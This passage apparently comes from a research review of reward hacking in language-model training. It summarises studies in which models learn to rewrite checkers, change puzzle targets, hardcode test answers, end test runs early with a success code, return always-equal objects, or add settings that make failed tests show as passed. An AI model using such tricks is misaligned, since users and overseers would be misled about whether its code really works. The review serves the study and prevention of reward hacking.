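| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks emerge slowly but are not safe. The broad pattern supports this, though the starting rates are rough. All six rates are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that each was measured on 640 stories. "Tuesday" would then have appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. A single appearance in 640 stories is consistent with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

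Adding a word to a story is also much easier than writing a working hack. One word in an otherwise ordinary story could earn the model the extra reward, but a hack may need several correct lines of code.

Other runs tested how the difficulty of the honest task affects hacking. The model had to follow a list of writing rules, and the secret word was "silver". The word appeared in half the answers after 38 steps when the rules were nearly impossible to satisfy all at once, after 47 to 51 steps when the task was trivially easy, and after 77 steps in one version of moderate difficulty. If all the attempts get the same score on the honest task, only the secret word affects the reward.

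The result for very hard tasks probably carries over to coding, but the result for easy tasks may not. In this experiment, the word earned extra reward even when the score was already perfect, whereas in coding, cheating usually adds no reward if the program can pass its tests without it.

The starting rate of hacking doesn't determine when it becomes common, either. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems with two kinds of loophole. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. In one comparison, a model with a higher starting rate reached onset later. The onset also shifted when they kept the same starting model but changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem.

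How quickly a model learns to hack also depends on chance. When Deng and colleagues repeated identical training ten times, the median onset of hacking in five of the runs differed from the median in the other five by about 24% on average. A study that trains each model only once therefore provides little evidence about small differences in how quickly models learn to hack.

The runs also suggest that developers can delay hacking without fixing the loophole. Putting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse, while the best orders Deng and colleagues found let the model train for almost twice as long before hacking took over. This fits amplification better than a fixed tendency to cheat, because whether a rare hack spreads depends partly on which honest solutions are competing with it at the time.

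### A few bad examples in earlier training

In Countdown-Code, a model has to reach a target number by doing basic arithmetic on a given set of numbers, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the checker, and returns edited versions of both. It can cheat by changing the target or by making the checker accept anything. Khalifa and colleagues can measure this cheating exactly, because software can always work out whether the arithmetic solves the original puzzle.

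They first gave eight off-the-shelf models reward training. Six improved at the puzzles without learning to cheat, but Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did learn to cheat. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended up cheating about 60% of the time, always by changing the target. On the puzzle above, it made 175 and then replaced the 57 in the file with 175.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before giving them reward training. They had kept every solution that passed the checker, as many developers do, and about 190 of these (1.2%) had passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at first, but most began to within 100 steps of reward training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate reached 96.3% in the final evaluation, where the model always picked the most likely next token. With ordinary random sampling, the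 rate was 85%.

Two of the smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat, despite having the same fine-tuning data and loophole.

Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples from the data, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest, and repeated the reward training. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles without cheating, more than under any other remedy they tried. The reward and the loophole were the same in both runs, so the difference came from the removed examples, which numbered fewer than 200.

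The form of the cheating supports the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the checker, which o4-mini had also done in some of its solutions. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was not trained on those solutions, did not rewrite the checker. Reward training seems to have determined how often the models cheated, while o4-mini's solutions influenced the method they used.

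However, the examples came from o4-mini, a reasoning model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so they don't show that the behaviour is a human habit. Its reward training may have produced the hacks that reward training then amplified in another model.

In another test, the researchers fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. The three models began cheating sooner when there were more cheats in the examples. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% in all three versions, including the one with only 100 cheats. It had stayed below 20% after seeing about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, so the share of cheats may matter more than the number. The model may also have been worse at the puzzles after only 2,000 examples, so that cheating raised its reward more.

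Changing the reward also limits cheating. In some runs, Khalifa and colleagues subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 whenever the model cheated. Even the smallest penalty kept cheating below 20%, even though cheating still earned 0.75 and a failed attempt earned nothing.

### From rewritten checkers to hardcoded answers

The strongest evidence in this study that training creates the behaviour comes from tasks that were not used in training. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models Python exercises from HumanEval and used a language model to look for hardcoded answers among the programs that passed the visible tests. After fine-tuning and reward training, the hardcoded share rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% only after reward training.

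One of Qwen3-8B's programs was supposed to sum the squares of the numbers in a list. It returned the expected 6 and 14 for the two tested lists and 0 for everything else. Countdown-Code had not rewarded this kind of hardcoding, since its cheats involved changing files. The models seem to have learned something more general, such as that passing the check is what counts.

Still, 3% or 4% of the passing programs were already hardcoded before this training, so the training didn't create the behaviour. The rise could also partly reflect a loss of skill, because the hardcoded share of passing programs goes up if the model writes fewer programs that really solve the problem.

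The prompt is another reason for caution, because it told the model, as the Countdown-Code prompt had, that it would be rewarded only if the test passed. A model could have learned to cheat when it sees that sentence, and might behave better when an ordinary user asks for help. The final rates were lower on harder problems from LeetCode, at 10% to 14%.

### Telling the model about the hacks first

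Some researchers tell a model about hacks instead of waiting for it to find them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or in extra training documents, and then trained it with coding rewards. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues used the same design with four models whose weights are public.

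The information covered three tricks: ending the test run early with a success code, returning an object that compares as equal to anything, and adding a settings file that makes failed tests show as passed. All four models learned to hack during 500 steps of training on hard contest problems, whether they had read about the tricks in the prompt or in documents. Prohibiting hacking in the prompt delayed the behaviour and made it less common, but didn't prevent it.

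One of the four was Llama-3.1-8B. It never learned to cheat in Countdown-Code, but that was evidently not a fixed trait. The contest problems were so hard that the models' honest success rate stayed close to zero when the prompt described the tricks, so training had few honest solutions to reward instead of hacks. Llama-3.1-8B could also pass by ending the tests with a single command, without editing the checker.

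The two Qwen models also learned to hardcode test answers, which wasn't one of the three tricks. Hu and colleagues noticed because some of these models' programs passed a stricter checker that blocked the three tricks but used the same test cases, and most of those passes were hardcoded. The models may have known about hardcoding from their original training, since it needs no special knowledge of the testing software.

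This design can't show that rewards alone create hacking, because the researchers supplied the idea. It does show that knowing about a hack is separate from having a reason to use it. Hu and colleagues also trained some agents with only the documents or only the reward, then showed those agents' programs to other agents. The other agents copied almost no hacks, which suggests that the original agents needed both the documents and the reward to hack often. But the test measured copying, so it is only indirect evidence about the original agents.

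### Changing only the checker

Helff and colleagues provide the main evidence that models without reward training don't take a shortcut much like hardcoding outputs. They gave each model 1,000 of their train puzzles and used the renaming test to count the answers that list the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule.

| Model | Lists on the 500 easier puzzles | Lists on 250 medium puzzles | Lists on 250 hard puzzles |
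|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight models without this kind of reward training | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contrast is weaker than it looks. GPT-5 nano produced 368 of the 500 lists, and two reward-trained OLMo models produced none. Helff and colleagues also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Three of the eight models in the last row are from the Ministral family and wrote valid answers only 47% to 61% of the time, so many of their attempts couldn't have passed as a rule or a list. For any one of the eight, finding no lists in 1,000 puzzles is still consistent with a true rate of up to 0.3%.

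Reward training therefore doesn't always lead to this shortcut, but more of it may make the shortcut more likely. OLMo-3.1 32B had the same kind of training as OLMo-3 32B but for longer. It produced 13 lists, while the earlier model produced none. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini also listed trains more often, although it found the real rule more often too. A model that considers more possible answers has more chances to come across a shortcut.

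A pair of training runs gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. One checker accepted lists, and the other renamed the trains first. In the run with the checker that accepted lists, the model's scores under the two checkers rose together until about step 250, then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart out of a possible 10. In the other run, the two scores stayed almost equal throughout.

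So the faulty checker caused the shortcut to spread. It's less certain that the checker created it, because Helff and colleagues don't report how often the model listed trains at the start. The scores were close, so it must have been rare, but a few lists among thousands of answers wouldn't have produced a visible gap. For Qwen3-4B, a rate of 0.09% was enough for the shortcut to start spreading.

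### Why GPT-OSS learned exploits more readily than Qwen 3

Some attempts to produce reward hacking fail. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 coding problems. The problems covered 26 kinds of exploit, each with a vulnerable checker and a hint that made the exploit possible to work out. Across many versions of the training, the models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

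Qwen3-4B belongs to the same family and learned to overwrite its tests within about 100 steps. The exploits probably explain the difference. In the LeetCode experiment, the same few lines of code worked on every problem, so each success reinforced the same trick. EleutherAI spread its problems over 26 kinds of exploit, some of which were difficult for the best public models of the time.

The researchers then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, each succeeded about 35% of the time, so both had learned how to find them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the checker in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in less than 5%.

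OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS with reinforcement learning before releasing it. Its tendency to exploit a checker could come from that training, from its pretraining data or from both, and these experiments can't separate the two. The comparison with Qwen therefore doesn't show that GPT-OSS behaves more like a pretrained model.

In a later report, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits, saved copies of the model during training, and tested each copy on kinds of exploit that weren't in the examples. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass".

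| Saved copy | Attempts that exploited the checker | Exploits with no such word in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | not given |
| 6 | 0.30% | 3 of 4 |
| 15 | 0.45% | 35 of 56 |
| 44 | 6.6% | 32 of 192 |
| 100 | 44% | not given |
| 228 | 61% | not given |

The rate for the first copy, about 3 in 10,000, is based on two exploits, so the true rate could be anywhere from less than one to about ten in 10,000. This copy had been through almost none of the new fine-tuning, so the figure isn't an estimate for a pretrained model but is close to the rate for GPT-OSS, as OpenAI released it, on problems with a hint about the exploit.

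The early exploits looked accidental, in that the model reasoned about the problem in an ordinary way and happened to write code that fooled the checker. Later, it more often wrote about the exploit first. If reward training works similarly, it may at first amplify a kind of mistake, with deliberate cheating coming later. Both sides of the dispute would then be partly right, because the act would be present from the start but the intention to cheat, as far as the model's written reasoning shows it, would develop during training. However, the researchers trained the model on examples of deliberate exploits and used no reward, so this only suggests what might happen in reinforcement learning.

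In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used rewards to train GPT-OSS 20B on coding tasks with loopholes. They tested it before and after training on contest problems from ImpossibleBench, where contradictory tests make an honest pass impossible. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on these problems, but only slightly on the repository tasks, which also have impossible tests.

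Khursheed and colleagues also tried to prevent the change. They first trained versions of the model to follow a set of written rules, including never to game an evaluation, but these versions still learned to cheat on the coding tasks. In some runs, about a quarter of each training step went to questions that rewarded the model for following its rules, but this didn't reduce cheating on ImpossibleBench either. Some of those questions were about not gaming a metric, but what the model learned from them in conversation apparently didn't carry over to code.

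### Wrong programs that didn't become more common

Rewarding wrong programs doesn't always make them more common. Zhang tested this in a preregistered experiment, training two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 MBPP exercises. One copy earned rewards for programs that passed the original tests, about three per exercise. The other earned rewards for programs that passed a separate set of about 105 tests per exercise.

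The copy with the weaker tests received 8.4 percentage points more reward. Some of the extra reward went to correct programs that failed a faulty test in the larger set. Zhang checked every disputed program and judged about 48% of them wrong. But the share of rewarded programs that were wrong didn't grow over 400 steps. On new exercises, the two copies' success rates differed by only 0.2 points.

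A longer experiment ran for 800 steps with two other small models and also found no growth. The result is fairly convincing for one model, but the data for the other were noisy enough to hide a rise of about four points.

Zhang also looked for the same errors before training. In nine of the 11 exercises where a particular error kept earning reward, that error was already at least as common in the untrained models' passing programs as in the trained models'. In those nine, training had neither created nor amplified the error, which passed because the tests were weak.

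Training could still have amplified the mistakes. In about 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so all the positive reinforcement went to wrong programs. This probably had no cumulative effect because the mistakes had little in common. On the exercise with the most persistent error, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. By contrast, overwriting `run_tests()` takes much the same code every time, and that code works on every problem.

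This also limits what we can conclude about hardcoding from the experiment. None of the wrong programs looked like deliberate hacks, so training may have had nothing reusable to amplify. The models were small and the exercises short. The results do show that a faulty test suite isn't enough by itself. A shortcut also has to appear during training, earn more reward than honest attempts, and be similar enough across problems for the reinforcement to accumulate.

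### Tracing the first hacks to human code

None of these experiments connects a model's first hacks to code that people wrote. Researchers could do this with a pretrained model whose training data is public. They would first need to sample about 10,000 programs from the model, because even if none contained hardcoding, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, about what EleutherAI measured for GPT-OSS.

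Researchers could search the pretraining data for tutorials that return a constant to satisfy a test, hardcoded solutions and published accounts of models that cheat. They could then pretrain a small model with and without these pages and give both versions the same reward training with visible tests. This would extend the comparison Khalifa and colleagues made with their fine-tuning data. If the version trained without the pages learned to hardcode just as quickly, the human examples would matter much less than the reward.
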